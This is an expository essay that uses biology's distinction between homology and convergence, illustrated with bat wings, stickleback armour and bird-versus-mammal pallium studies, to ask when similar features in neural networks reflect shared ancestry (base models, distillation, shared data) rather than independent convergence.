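# Homology, convergence and shared ancestry in comparisons between neural networks

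## What homology and convergence mean, and why the difference matters for networks

In biology, homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and homoplasy is similarity that arose separately in each lineage. A human arm and a bat's wing contain the same bones because humans and bats descend from an animal that had them. Bats and dragonflies evolved wings separately, since no common ancestor of the two flew. Biologists use homologies to work out which species are related. To judge whether evolution tends to reach the same solution repeatedly, they need homoplasies, because a trait that many species inherited from one ancestor is evidence of only one origin.

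The same problem comes up with artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems. Researchers often find that two networks behave alike or have similar patterns of internal activity. Many networks descend from other networks, because developers copy a trained model, adjust it and release it under a new name, or train a new model on text that an older one generated. Some of the similarity between such models comes from shared ancestry, so it is not evidence that learning tends towards one result.

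### Owen, Darwin and Lankester

In the glossary to his 1843 lectures, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", and an analogue as a part that does the same job in one animal as a different part does in another. Neither definition mentions descent, and the first leaves open what makes an organ the same if its form and function can both change.

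In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin explained why a human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin share a set of bones. He noted that such bones can change size and shape almost without limit while staying connected in the same order. He thought it hopeless to explain the shared pattern by its usefulness, since the limbs have such different uses. Descent explains it easily, because if the ancestor of all mammals had limbs on this plan, natural selection could lengthen some bones, shorten others and wrap the whole limb in membrane without tending to rearrange the bones.

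Eleven years later, in *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*, the zoologist Ray Lankester complained that his colleagues had accepted Darwin but still used Owen's word in its old sense, in which "the same" meant "matching an ideal type". He proposed splitting it into two terms. Homogeny is the likeness between organs in two animals that both descend from a single organ in a common ancestor. Homoplasy is close resemblance of form without such a history, which Lankester attributed mainly to similar forces acting on similar material. Later biologists kept "homoplasy" but dropped "homogeny" and gave its meaning to "homology".

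Lankester's best example is the heart. Birds and mammals both have hearts with four chambers, but their common ancestor probably had three, with a single undivided ventricle. The ventricle as a whole is therefore homologous, inherited from that ancestor, while its division into left and right is a homoplasy that evolved separately in each lineage. Lankester thought the demands of keeping a body warm had produced the division in both.

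The meaning of "analogy" has been less settled. Lankester used it for any two organs with the same function, whether or not they look alike. Modern textbooks use it more narrowly. *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (Thanukos, 2008) reserves it for likeness that evolved independently from different starting points, and counts it as one kind of homoplasy. The other kinds it lists are parallel evolution, in which lineages that were already similar undergo the same change, and reversal, in which a lineage goes back to an ancestral trait. This report uses "analogy" for what these definitions share, a likeness of function that was not inherited from a common ancestor. Convergence occurs when separate lineages independently arrive at a similar trait. Some biologists restrict the word to lineages that began differently, but the broader sense suits networks better because they often begin alike.

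### Bat wings and bird wings

Whether the wings of bats and birds are homologous depends on the trait being compared. Both wings contain a humerus, a radius, an ulna and digits, in that order, as did the forelimbs of their flightless ancestors. But the flying surfaces differ. According to Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs*, the whole forearm supports a bird's wing, whereas a bat stretches a membrane across its second to fifth digits. McCune and Schimenti (2012) write in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* that the two are homologous as forelimbs of tetrapods (the four-limbed vertebrates) but not as wings at any level. A statement of homology should therefore name both the trait and the group of organisms across which it holds.

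Whether a trait is homologous depends on the group being compared. Among bats alone, wings are homologous. *Comparative single-cell analyses reveal evolutionary repurposing of a conserved gene programme* (Schindler, Feregrino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that flight began in the most recent common ancestor of all living bats, because the oldest known bat fossil already has wings. As far as anyone can tell, flight evolved only once among the well over a thousand species of bat.

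Whether two structures count as homologous can also depend on the level at which they are described. Schindler and colleagues compared individual cells from the embryonic limbs of bats and mice to find out where the membrane between a bat's fingers comes from. It grows from connective-tissue cells that switch on a set of genes, including *MEIS2* and *TBX3*. Mice have this gene programme too, but it acts in the part of the limb nearest the body. When the team switched on the two genes in the outer limbs of mouse embryos, some of the digits fused. So the wing is new to bats, but the forelimb it evolved from and the gene programme that builds its membrane are both older.

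Two species can also inherit a structure from a common ancestor and then independently evolve the same function for it. Thanukos describes a protein, zeta-crystallin, that llamas and guinea pigs appear to have inherited from a common ancestor, in which it probably catalysed chemical reactions. Each lineage later began using it in the lens of the eye. The protein is homologous in the two animals, but its function in the lens is a homoplasy.

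### How a network is made

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Its architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, which sets out how many layers there are, how many units are in each layer, and which units feed into which. The adjustable numbers are called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another, and large models have billions of them.

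Before training, a program draws a network's starting weights at random. The initialization scheme is the rule for the draw, such as "take each weight from a bell curve of this width". The random seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two networks with the same scheme but different seeds can therefore have no starting weights in common. If they have the same architecture, scheme and seed, they normally start out identical.

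Next comes pretraining, the long first stage of learning. A language model receives text that a tokenizer has cut into short pieces, and for each piece it computes a guess at what follows. The training algorithm scores the error, called the loss L, and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After a very large number of steps, the random weights have become useful, and the result is a base model.

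Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model, so most start from someone else's. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, and keeps most of the weights close to where they were. One popular base model can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's behavior even if it starts from its own random weights and has a different architecture, so descent between networks does not require copied weights.

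When a trained network receives an input, every unit takes on some value, and the list of values across a layer is the network's representation of that input. This list can be treated as a vector h in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve in this part of the image". The network often represents a feature as a direction d in that space, so that the dot product h · d is large when the input has the property and small when it lacks it. Features can combine to form other features. In an image network, for example, units that respond to wheels and units that respond to windows can feed a unit that responds to cars. Researchers call a connected group like this a circuit.

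The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits. The interesting version is about convergence, and holds that networks that learned separately end up with the same features because the task, the data or the mathematics of training favours them. Only features that arose separately can support this version. Ten copies of one trained network would confirm the hypothesis if it were read literally, but they would not be evidence of convergence, because their shared features arose only once.

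### Ten models, one feature

Suppose a researcher examines ten language models, all fine-tuned from one base model, and finds in each a direction that tracks whether text is polite. If the base model already had the direction, it arose once and the ten models inherited it. They would then provide only one observation of whether networks tend to learn this feature, which is weaker evidence for universality than ten independently trained models would give.

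A calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a fresh training run produces the feature, and compare two views: that the feature is close to inevitable (p = 0.95), and that it is as likely as not (p = 0.5). If the ten models came from ten independent runs, the chance that all of them show the feature is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, on the first view and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, on the second. The finding then favours the first view by roughly 600 to 1. If a single run produced the feature and fine-tuning preserved it, the chances are 0.95 and 0.5, and the finding favours the first view by less than 2 to 1. Most real collections of models fall between these extremes, and statisticians use the effective sample size to measure such cases.

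Lankester gave a parallel for this in 1870. Two peoples who have never met may each devise a stone axe of much the same shape. That likeness is homoplastic, because they shared only what Huxley called the school of necessity. One of the peoples then improves its axe, and slightly different versions spread through its branches, all derived from one pattern. A fine-tuned model is like one of those later versions.

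A shared base does not prove that the likeness is inherited. The base may have had no politeness direction, and ten developers may each have created one by fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts. The feature would then have arisen up to ten times, although from the same starting material and possibly from the same transcripts. Or the direction may be inherited while its use is new, as with the protein in the llama's eye. Several developers might separately have trained their models to answer rude requests more curtly, with each model relying on a direction the base already had. As with the wings, whether the likeness is inherited depends on whether the trait in question is the direction, the circuit that computes it, or the behaviour it drives.

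The difference between homology and convergence affects what a finding in one network lets researchers predict about another. McCune and Schimenti point out that homology is the reason findings in laboratory animals generalize at all. Mechanisms of gene regulation that all organisms with a cell nucleus share can be studied in fruit flies, but a study of the liver has to use a vertebrate because only vertebrates have livers. The same reasoning applies to models. Someone who finds a feature in a base model has good reason to look for it in the fine-tuned descendants, because they may have inherited it. Inheritance gives no reason to expect the feature in a model that another laboratory trained from scratch. Expecting it there requires knowing that it has arisen separately before, preferably under varied conditions.

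The difference also affects whether agreement between models is evidence about the world. Suppose ten models give the same year for a poorly documented battle. Their agreement is some evidence for that year if they learned it from separate sources, but if they all descend from one base model that learned it from a single mistaken encyclopedia page, their ten answers are no better evidence than that page. The same problem affects the larger claim that networks represent things alike because the world has that structure. Their similar representations can be evidence for the structure only to the extent that the networks did not get the similarity from each other or from a common source.

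The battle example also shows where the biological comparison begins to fit less well. Two networks with unrelated starting weights can still have been trained on the same page. A biologist would see training data less as an ancestor than as an environment, one of the outside forces that Lankester held responsible for homoplasy. On that view, a feature found in both networks has arisen twice, which is real evidence that such data tend to produce it. It is poor evidence that other data would produce the feature, and even poorer evidence that the page was accurate. For networks, it is therefore safer to use a broader concept than ancestry: shared origin, which covers anything two networks have in common through their history, whether starting weights, data, a teacher, architecture or tokenizer. An independent origin is one separate emergence of a trait, and anyone claiming independence should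 state which of those things the networks did not share.

To tell homology from convergence in real models, we start with the tests biologists use for inherited similarity. We then list what the networks share and check that list against their pedigree, the record of how each model was made and what it derives from. Next, we measure the similarity against a baseline, vary starting weights, training data and distillation one at a time, and count the independent origins that remain.

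## How biologists decide whether a likeness was inherited

A biologist who suspects that two structures descend from one ancestral structure starts by comparing them directly. As Darwin's limb bones showed, position is a better guide than shape. Anatomists could match bones this way long before most of them accepted evolution. *Homology judgements of pre-evolutionary naturalists explained by general human shape matching abilities* attributes their success to an ordinary human ability to match shapes. The experimenters marked dots on an arm bone from one mammal and asked untrained people to find the corresponding points on a bone from another. The mammals were a dolphin, a whale, an otter and a monkey. This ability is useful for finding candidates, but it leads people to match any two things of similar form, whatever their history.

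Studying embryos can reveal a match that isn't visible in adults. A reptile's jaw hinges on two bones, the quadrate and the articular. A mammal's jaw has a different hinge, and its middle ear contains two small bones, the anvil and the hammer, that reptiles seem to lack. In 1837 the anatomist Karl Reichert traced these ear bones in mammal embryos and found that they form at the back of the embryonic jaw, in the same place as a reptile's hinge bones. Paleontologists later found fossils of intermediate animals that had both hinges side by side.

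A difference in development is harder to interpret. The embryologist Gavin de Beer pointed out in 1971 that the gut forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks and from its floor in lampreys, though nobody doubts that both inherited a gut. So a shared developmental route is decent evidence for homology, but a different route is weaker evidence against it. Much of the dispute over bird brains depends on this asymmetry.

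### Patterson's three tests

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson organised this practice into three tests, which he called similarity, conjunction and congruence. *Revision of Ardissoneaceae (Bacillariophyta, Mediophyceae) from Micronesian populations*, a taxonomic study of single-celled algae, summarises his view that similarity in shape, form or development is enough to propose a homology and that congruence is the decisive test.

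Conjunction is the simplest of the three tests. Under this test, two structures that occur together in one organism are not homologous with each other. Human arms and bird wings pass because no animal has both; an animal that did would refute the homology. Repeated parts are the known exception. The vertebrae of one spine correspond to each other, and Owen called this correspondence within a single body serial homology. Genes can also be repeated. A person carries several globin genes, all descended by duplication from one ancestral gene. Two structures that fail the conjunction test therefore either have separate origins or exist because an ancestor duplicated the original.

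Many false candidates pass the tests of both similarity and conjunction. Congruence tests whether the trait's distribution fits the family tree that other traits support. In the tree ((bat, mouse),(bird, crocodile)), the brackets pair each species with its closest relative in the set. If wings evolved separately in bats and birds, two changes are needed. If the common ancestor of all four had wings, three are needed, one gain and separate losses in the lineages leading to mice and crocodiles. Parsimony, the rule of preferring the history with the fewest changes, therefore favours two origins.

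The count of three changes includes the original gain of wings, which needs justification. These four species alone don't show whether their common ancestor started out wingless, so without further evidence the two histories tie at two changes each. Biologists break the tie with an outgroup, a species whose lineage split off earlier, such as a frog. Frogs have no wings, so if the common ancestor of the other four had wings, its lineage must have gained them after splitting from the frogs' lineage.

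Parsimony in this form also treats gains and losses as equally likely, which is doubtful for something as complicated as a wing. Suppose a gain counts as g steps and a loss as one. Two gains then take 2g steps, while one gain and two losses take g + 2, so a single origin takes fewer steps once g is greater than 2. Adding more species strengthens the case for two origins. Opossums, lizards and turtles are all wingless and branch off separately between bats and birds, so each adds a loss to the single-origin history. With n losses, a single origin takes fewer steps only if g is greater than n.

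The consistency index measures how well a trait fits a tree:

consistency index = minimum possible number of changes ÷ number of changes the tree requires

A trait that is either present or absent, and that varies among the species, needs at least one change. Wings need two changes on this tree, so their index is 1/2. A trait that arose once and never disappeared scores 1. The index tends to fall as more species are added, because each added species is another opportunity for a separate gain or loss, so comparing scores between large and small trees is biased against the large ones.

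All of this depends on having the right tree, and the tree has to come from traits other than the one under test. Someone who built a tree from wings alone would pair the bat with the bird. Wings would then need only one change and score a perfect 1, whatever had really happened. Other traits prevent this:

| Trait | Changes if bat pairs with mouse | Changes if bat pairs with bird |
|---|---|---|
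| Hair | 1 | 2 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 |
| Three bones in the middle ear | 1 | 2 |
| Wings | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Leaving wings out further strengthens the case for the usual tree, which then requires three changes while the alternative requires six. One convergent trait has little effect in a dataset with hundreds of traits. Convergence is more likely to produce a wrong tree when the dataset is small or its traits all respond to the same pressure. For instance, trees built from some hearing genes group echolocating bats with dolphins.

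This soon becomes impossible to do by hand, because four species allow 15 different rooted trees and ten allow 34,459,425. The algae study therefore used a program to search for the trees that explained its table of traits with the fewest changes, and repeated the search 1,000 times.

The choice of species can also determine the answer. Bats, mice, birds and crocodiles all have four-chambered hearts, so on the four-species tree the divided ventricle appears to have evolved once, with an index of 1. Lankester thought it had evolved twice, and adding turtles and lizards, whose ventricles are not fully divided, supports his view. According to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026), genetic data place turtles nearer to birds and crocodiles than to lizards. On that tree,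 a single origin needs three changes (one gain and two losses), while separate gains in mammals and in the ancestor of birds and crocodiles need only two, so the index drops to 1/2.

### Separate origins that use inherited parts

Patterson's tests sort likenesses into inherited and not inherited, but some likenesses are both, depending on whether the trait being compared is the finished structure or the machinery that builds it.

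In parallelism, related lineages separately evolve the same trait using developmental machinery they all inherited. Such a trait passes Patterson's tests of similarity and conjunction and fails only congruence. The three-spined stickleback is a well-studied example. When the ice sheets retreated, these sea fish colonised many new lakes, and lake populations repeatedly lost the spines on their pelvis. In 2010 Yingguang Frank Chan and colleagues traced the loss in several populations to deletions of one stretch of DNA, a switch that turns on the gene *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The deletions differ between lakes, which shows that the populations lost their spines separately, though they all started with the same gene and switch.

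The fish also lost most of their armour plates in lake after lake, but this change has a different history. Pamela Colosimo and colleagues found in 2005 that most of the low-armour populations carry closely related versions of a gene called *Eda*. The low-armour version is far older than the lakes, and a small share of the fish in the sea still carry it. Natural selection made it common many times, so the loss of armour has many origins if we count changes in populations, but close to one if we count mutations.

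Deep homology applies to much more distantly related species. Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll introduced the term in 1997 for structures that were not inherited from a common ancestor but whose development is controlled by genes that were. The standard example is a fly's leg and a mouse's leg. The last common ancestor of flies and mice lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing like either leg. The gene *Distal-less* is active towards the tip of a fly's developing leg, as its vertebrate counterparts, the *Dlx* genes, are in a mouse's. The gene *hedgehog* helps to set the front-to-back pattern in the fly, as *Sonic hedgehog* does in the mouse. Near the body, flies use *homothorax* and mice use *Meis* genes, the family that became active further out in bats' limbs and produced the wing membrane.

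Shubin, Tabin and Carroll proposed that the common ancestor already used genes such as *Distal-less* to pattern some kind of outgrowth. Alternatively, the genes may have had other functions in that ancestor, and each lineage recruited them for limbs separately. *Distal-less* is also active in the nervous system, so its activity in two kinds of limb proves little by itself. The case for inheritance gets stronger as more genes are found to act in the same arrangement, because the lineages would have had to arrive at the whole arrangement separately.

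The philosophers Russell Powell and Adrian Currie have drawn out what this means for claims about repeatability. If two lineages reach the same result with shared machinery, the repetition is weaker evidence that evolution would reach that result from another starting point. Some invented numbers make the size of the problem clear. Say that lineages with a certain piece of developmental machinery evolve a trait 90% of the time, that lineages without it do so 5% of the time, and that only one history in ten produces the machinery at all. The chance of the trait from a fresh start is then

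0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

A biologist who studies ten lineages that all inherited the machinery will see the trait arise about nine times, and could easily conclude that it is nearly inevitable. The nine origins are real evidence, but only of how often the trait arises in lineages that have the machinery.

Powell decides whether shared machinery makes a convergence suspect by looking at how specific that machinery is to the outcome. All animals share DNA and cells, and nobody thinks this makes every convergence suspect. A gene that helps to build dozens of organs does little to explain why two lineages built the same one, while a switch that controls only pelvic spines explains a good deal. I expect most separately trained networks to be closer to the sticklebacks than to bats and dragonflies, because they often share an architecture and a training method.

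### Is the bird pallium homologous to the mammalian neocortex?

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, a sheet of six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and their pallium consists mainly of clusters of neurons, yet some birds rival non-human primates in intelligence. The last common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles lived about 320 million years ago. Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether the neocortex and some part of the bird pallium come from the same structure in that animal.

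Birds and mammals have similar wiring for sensory signals, which pass through three kinds of excitatory neurons (neurons that activate the cells they contact). Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. These feed output neurons, whose fibres leave the pallium. In a mouse, input neurons are mostly in layer 4, integrator neurons in layers 2 and 3, and output neurons in layers 5 and 6. In a bird, the three kinds occupy separate regions of the dorsal ventricular ridge, the large lower part of the pallium. These regions are called the entopallium, the nidopallium and the arcopallium, respectively. *Conscious birds* describes layers, columns and repeated circuits in the bird pallium, but only in its sensory areas.

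Some researchers treat the shared circuit as a sign of common descent. Others compare where the neurons originate in the embryo, and these origins differ. The neocortex grows from a region called the dorsal pallium, while the ridge grows mostly from the ventral pallium, which in mice mainly produces parts of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. On this second view, the circuits evolved separately.

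Birds also have another three-station circuit, in a region called the hyperpallium, which does grow from the dorsal pallium. Since both circuits are in one brain, by Patterson's conjunction test at most one can be the homologue of the neocortical circuit, unless one is a duplicate of the other.

In February 2025 *Science* published three studies of the problem that used different kinds of evidence. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues focused on development in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They injected chick embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which labels neurons formed around the time of the injection. Injections on days 4, 6 and 8 showed the order in which the parts of the circuit form.

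In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form early, before the input neurons of layer 4, and the integrators of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's ridge, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form at that level of the brain are not part of the circuit. The hyperpallium follows neither order. Most of its neurons form on the later days and settle in all three stations regardless of when they formed. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas the chick's ridge needs at least two kinds of stem cell, in different places.

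In geckos, the ridge forms input neurons first, as in chicks, but the dorsal cortex forms output neurons first, as in mice. This could mean that mammals and geckos inherited a dorsal circuit whose development later changed in birds. However, the team studied only eight gecko embryos across the three injection times and did no statistical tests on the gecko data.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. They pooled the two sets and used a program to group similar cells. Inhibitory neurons (which dampen the activity of others) from both species fell into the same groups, but excitatory neurons mostly did not, and four of their six groups came almost entirely from one species. The one clear match was between cells found mainly in the chick's mesopallium, another part of the ridge, and mouse neurons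 from the deep layers and nearby lateral regions.

They concluded that the circuits converged. They assumed that homologous circuits keep the same developmental programme, and had some support for this because the cerebellum, which birds, reptiles and mammals all inherited, forms in the same order in each. But the cerebellum is only one structure, and de Beer's example of the gut contradicts the assumption. They acknowledged that their methods cannot definitively rule out homology, and that an inherited circuit could have kept its function while its development changed.

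They also called convergence the more parsimonious explanation, but a simple count of changes favors a single origin. Mammals, birds and reptiles all have such a circuit, and nobody has described one in amphibians. One gain in their common ancestor would explain this pattern, while separate origins need at least two. Convergence is more parsimonious only if the changes in birth order, embryonic position and gene activity that a single origin would require outweigh an extra gain. They may well do so, but biologists have not agreed on how much weight to give a reversal in the order in which neurons form.

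A mathematical model in the same paper adds less than the experiments do. The team simulated random networks that grew at the rates measured in chicks and mice, and both sets of networks developed similar spontaneous activity. This shows that different growth rates can lead to similar behaviour, but not that natural selection produced the similarity in the two lineages.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024; final version in *Science*), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from the adult chicken pallium. They added new lizard and mouse data and matched cell types with three different methods in case one gave a false match. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron had a clear mouse counterpart. One of them is spread across the whole chicken pallium, while its mouse counterpart sits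 in a small part of the amygdala, so the cell type was conserved even though its location changed. In the hippocampal region, even the excitatory neurons matched.

Elsewhere the excitatory neurons had diverged, again except in the mesopallium, where they resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex. Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium, which start in different parts of the embryo, become more alike late in development. Neurons in different species can converge in the same way, so it is risky to infer ancestry directly from gene activity in adult cells.

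The remaining paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), examined enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells. The team trained two neural networks on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data to predict from the DNA sequence alone which type of brain cell uses a given stretch. They ran the mammal networks on chicken sequences to see which cell types the networks predicted. They also compared the short DNA patterns the networks had learned and how much each DNA letter contributed to their predictions. For one mouse enhancer active in astrocytes, a type of support cell, the mouse network's letter-by-letter scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the chicken network's scores for astrocytes and −0.25 with its scores for a different type of support cell.

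Support cells and inhibitory neurons matched well by these measures. Excitatory neurons matched loosely, often one type to several. Mesopallial neurons were again closest to deep-layer neurons, but Hecker and colleagues also found some resemblance between the hyperpallium and nidopallium and the upper layers of the neocortex, where Zaremba's team saw mainly divergence. According to the published paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years*, the matches come from regulatory programmes that probably existed in the common ancestor and that later lineages modified or put to new uses. The bat's wing also arose from an inherited programme used in a new place, and if the same happened here, the circuit itself could still be new.

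Put together, the three kinds of evidence suggest different mammalian counterparts for the same bird region:

| Bird region | By embryonic origin | By gene activity and enhancers | By role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entopallium | Amygdala and smell cortex | Moderate likeness to layer 4 | Layer 4 |
| Nidopallium | Amygdala and smell cortex | Largely diverged; some likeness to upper layers and smell cortex | Layers 2 and 3 |
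| Mesopallium | Claustrum and insular cortex | Deep layers and claustrum | Layers 2 and 3 |
| Hyperpallium | Neocortex | Largely diverged; close to the bird's own nidopallium | All three stations |

The evidence conflicts most clearly for the mesopallium. It lies outside the basic three-station circuit but acts as an integrator, which would make it a counterpart of the upper layers. The genes it expresses link it instead to the deep layers and to the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, and its embryonic origin also links it to the claustrum. In her doctoral thesis, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes* (2025), Zaremba described the overall result as a mosaic. She found little support for the homologies based on circuits and more for those based on development, but no simple one-to-one match between regions.

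*The proto-cortical amygdala* lists important connections that the reptilian ridge shares with the mammalian amygdala, including inputs from the thalamus and from sensory areas. Wiring therefore does not single out the neocortex as the ridge's natural counterpart. The shared connections would fit the view of researchers who go by embryonic origin.

Work in 2026 has added detail but not settled the argument. He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, combined existing data on 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. Such comparisons usually use only genes with a single counterpart in every species, but few of those remain after 500 million years of gene duplication. The three researchers instead grouped related genes into 5,419 sets and compared the average activity of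 each set. The bird's nidopallium and hyperpallium again grouped together, and were most closely linked to the reptilian ridge. Because the data were not new, the study is more a check on the method of comparison than a new set of observations.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced connections in pigeons between the entopallium and part of the mesopallium. Connections run in both directions, but far more lead from the entopallium to the mesopallium than back, and some mesopallial neurons both receive signals from the entopallium and send signals to it. These findings make the functional likeness to mammalian vision more precise, but they have little bearing on ancestry, since a good circuit design would be just as useful whether or not a bird inherited it.

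The embryonic evidence depends on a disputed map of the pallium. Jiménez and colleagues describe one model with four divisions, another with six, and a third in which the bird pallium is a continuous arrangement of functional columns. If the third is right, the difference between "dorsal" and "ventral" origin matters much less. Their comparison of turtles and geckos suggests that the common ancestor already had a dorsal ventricular ridge along with medial and lateral cortical regions. The laboratories are also not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno led the birth-order study, jointly supervised Zaremba's, and is an author of the turtle and gecko work.

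Whether a likeness was inherited depends on which part of the pallium is being compared. Birds and mammals inherited a pallium, its inhibitory neurons and much of the hippocampal region. The excitatory neurons of the mesopallium probably have inherited counterparts in mammals. The three-station sensory circuit more likely than not evolved separately in the two groups, mainly because so many aspects of its development differ at once. Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Those wings also contain inherited arm bones, much as the circuits contain inherited inhibitory neurons. If the circuit did evolve twice, both brains already had a pallium, a thalamus feeding it and the same set of inhibitory cells. Two origins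 under those conditions are evidence that a vertebrate pallium tends to produce such a circuit, but much weaker evidence about brains that start from something else.

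## List what the networks share

A researcher comparing two neural networks can begin by listing every route by which they could have come to agree, because there is usually some record of what went into them. Biologists who compare bird and mammal brains have to infer what the two lineages started with, since the common ancestor died out hundreds of millions of years ago. It is best to write the list before measuring how alike the networks are, because a striking result makes it tempting to leave out awkward entries. Five routes cover most cases: the same starting weights or base model, the same initialization scheme, overlapping training data, a common teacher, and the same architecture and tokenizer.

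### Five routes to agreement

Networks inherit the most when they start from copies of the same trained weights. When two developers fine-tune one base model, both resulting models start with all its features, circuits and mistakes, including accidents that no other training run would repeat. The biological counterpart is descent, but an animal inherits genes and must develop from them afresh, while a fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent had learned. Developers can also merge several trained models into one, so a network may have many parents. Two networks that share only their random starting weights inherit no learned features, though those weights may still lead them to learn the same ones.

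Two networks that share an initialization scheme have much less in common. The scheme sets how large the starting weights tend to be, which affects how training proceeds. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that under some scalings a network can fit its data while its weights barely move, which leaves its internal features close to random. The nearest biological counterpart is developmental constraint, where the way an organism grows makes some forms easier to produce than others. But animals inherit their constraints, whereas engineers often use the software's default scheme and can replace it with a line of code. Some schemes are also so common that sharing one rarely explains why two particular networks are more alike than any other two.

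Overlapping training data exposes both networks to the same facts, phrases and errors, much as a common environment exposes two species to the same climate. The analogy is limited because an environment acts through selection, over many generations, on traits that organisms already have, whereas each training document directly shifts a network's weights a little. It is also weaker because both training sets can contain the same document, word for word.

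Learning from a common teacher resembles horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium passes a gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, to an unrelated bacterium. A teacher's outputs can pass on its answers, style and mistakes, and in subliminal learning they even pass on traits that seem unrelated to the text. But the bacterium receives the gene itself, while the student receives only text and has to form its own circuits for producing such text. Two students of one teacher may therefore share an inherited behaviour but produce it with circuits that formed separately.

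Developers now train models on large amounts of model-written text. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of training data for the language model Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion of these were web text that a model had reworded. Such text also passes between model families. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a set of Portuguese models whose training text includes about 9.3 billion tokens written by three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) explains that Microsoft trained Phi-4-Mini on the synthetic text it had made for the larger Phi-4, so the two models have a teacher in common whether or not anyone lists one.

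A shared architecture makes the same calculations easy for both networks. Convolutional image networks, for example, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so they start out treating an object much the same wherever it appears. A shared tokenizer gives two language models the same units of text. These are developmental constraints too, but species with the same body plan are usually related, while laboratories can copy an architecture from a paper without their models having anything else in common. A tokenizer's vocabulary, however, is a file, and a developer who copies or extends it creates a small case of real descent.

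Something the networks share is relevant only if it could have given them the trait in question. Two models that give the same wrong year for a battle could have learned it from the same web page, but not from a shared tokenizer.

### Is shared training data ancestry or environment?

The argument for treating training data as environment, which the battle example introduced, is that documents contain no features. A photograph of a wheel doesn't contain a wheel detector, so each network has to form its own. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, counting training data among the "ecological constraints" on a network, along with its architecture and learning objective.

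The case for shared ancestry is strongest when networks have particular training documents in common. Scholars who work out how medieval manuscripts are related rely on shared mistakes. If two copies of a text omit the same line, one probably derives from the other, or both derive from a copy that lacked it. Shared correct readings prove much less, because careful scribes would preserve them anyway. Two language models that repeat the same wrong date from an encyclopedia page are like the two faulty copies. Neither the historical facts nor the way models learn would favour that date, and both models got it from the page.

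Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different traits. A useful test is whether the trait would change if someone edited the document and retrained the networks. If the document gave a new date, both networks would probably repeat it, so that answer is inherited. Their ability to represent dates would change little, because it is a response to millions of documents. Many cases fall in between. A page may appear on a thousand websites, so counting documents can overstate the number of sources. Two datasets with no documents in common may also be related, because writers copy, translate and imitate one another.

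To say that a feature depends on "the data" can therefore mean three things, and each needs its own comparison:

| What the feature may depend on | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The same documents | Train networks on separate halves of one web crawl, with duplicates removed |
| The same kind of human-made source | Train networks on different kinds of source about the same things, such as tourists' photographs and footage from automatic wildlife cameras |
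| The world those sources describe | Keep the kind of source fixed and change the world, for example by rendering pictures of simulated worlds with different regularities |

If the feature appears in both halves of the crawl, it does not depend on the particular documents in either half. If it also appears in networks trained on data from the wildlife cameras, it does not depend on the habits of photographers. A feature that depends on the world itself should persist when the data source changes and should change if the world changes.

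This ordering is our own, although Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes a similar scale. On that scale, agreement between models with the same training data is weak evidence, because stronger models may just be better at picking up the dataset's quirks. Agreement across different datasets is stronger evidence, and agreement across different types of data, such as text and images, is stronger still. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so agreement between a vision model and a language model mostly shows that a feature does not depend on one kind of human-made source. The feature may still depend on human selection of some kind.

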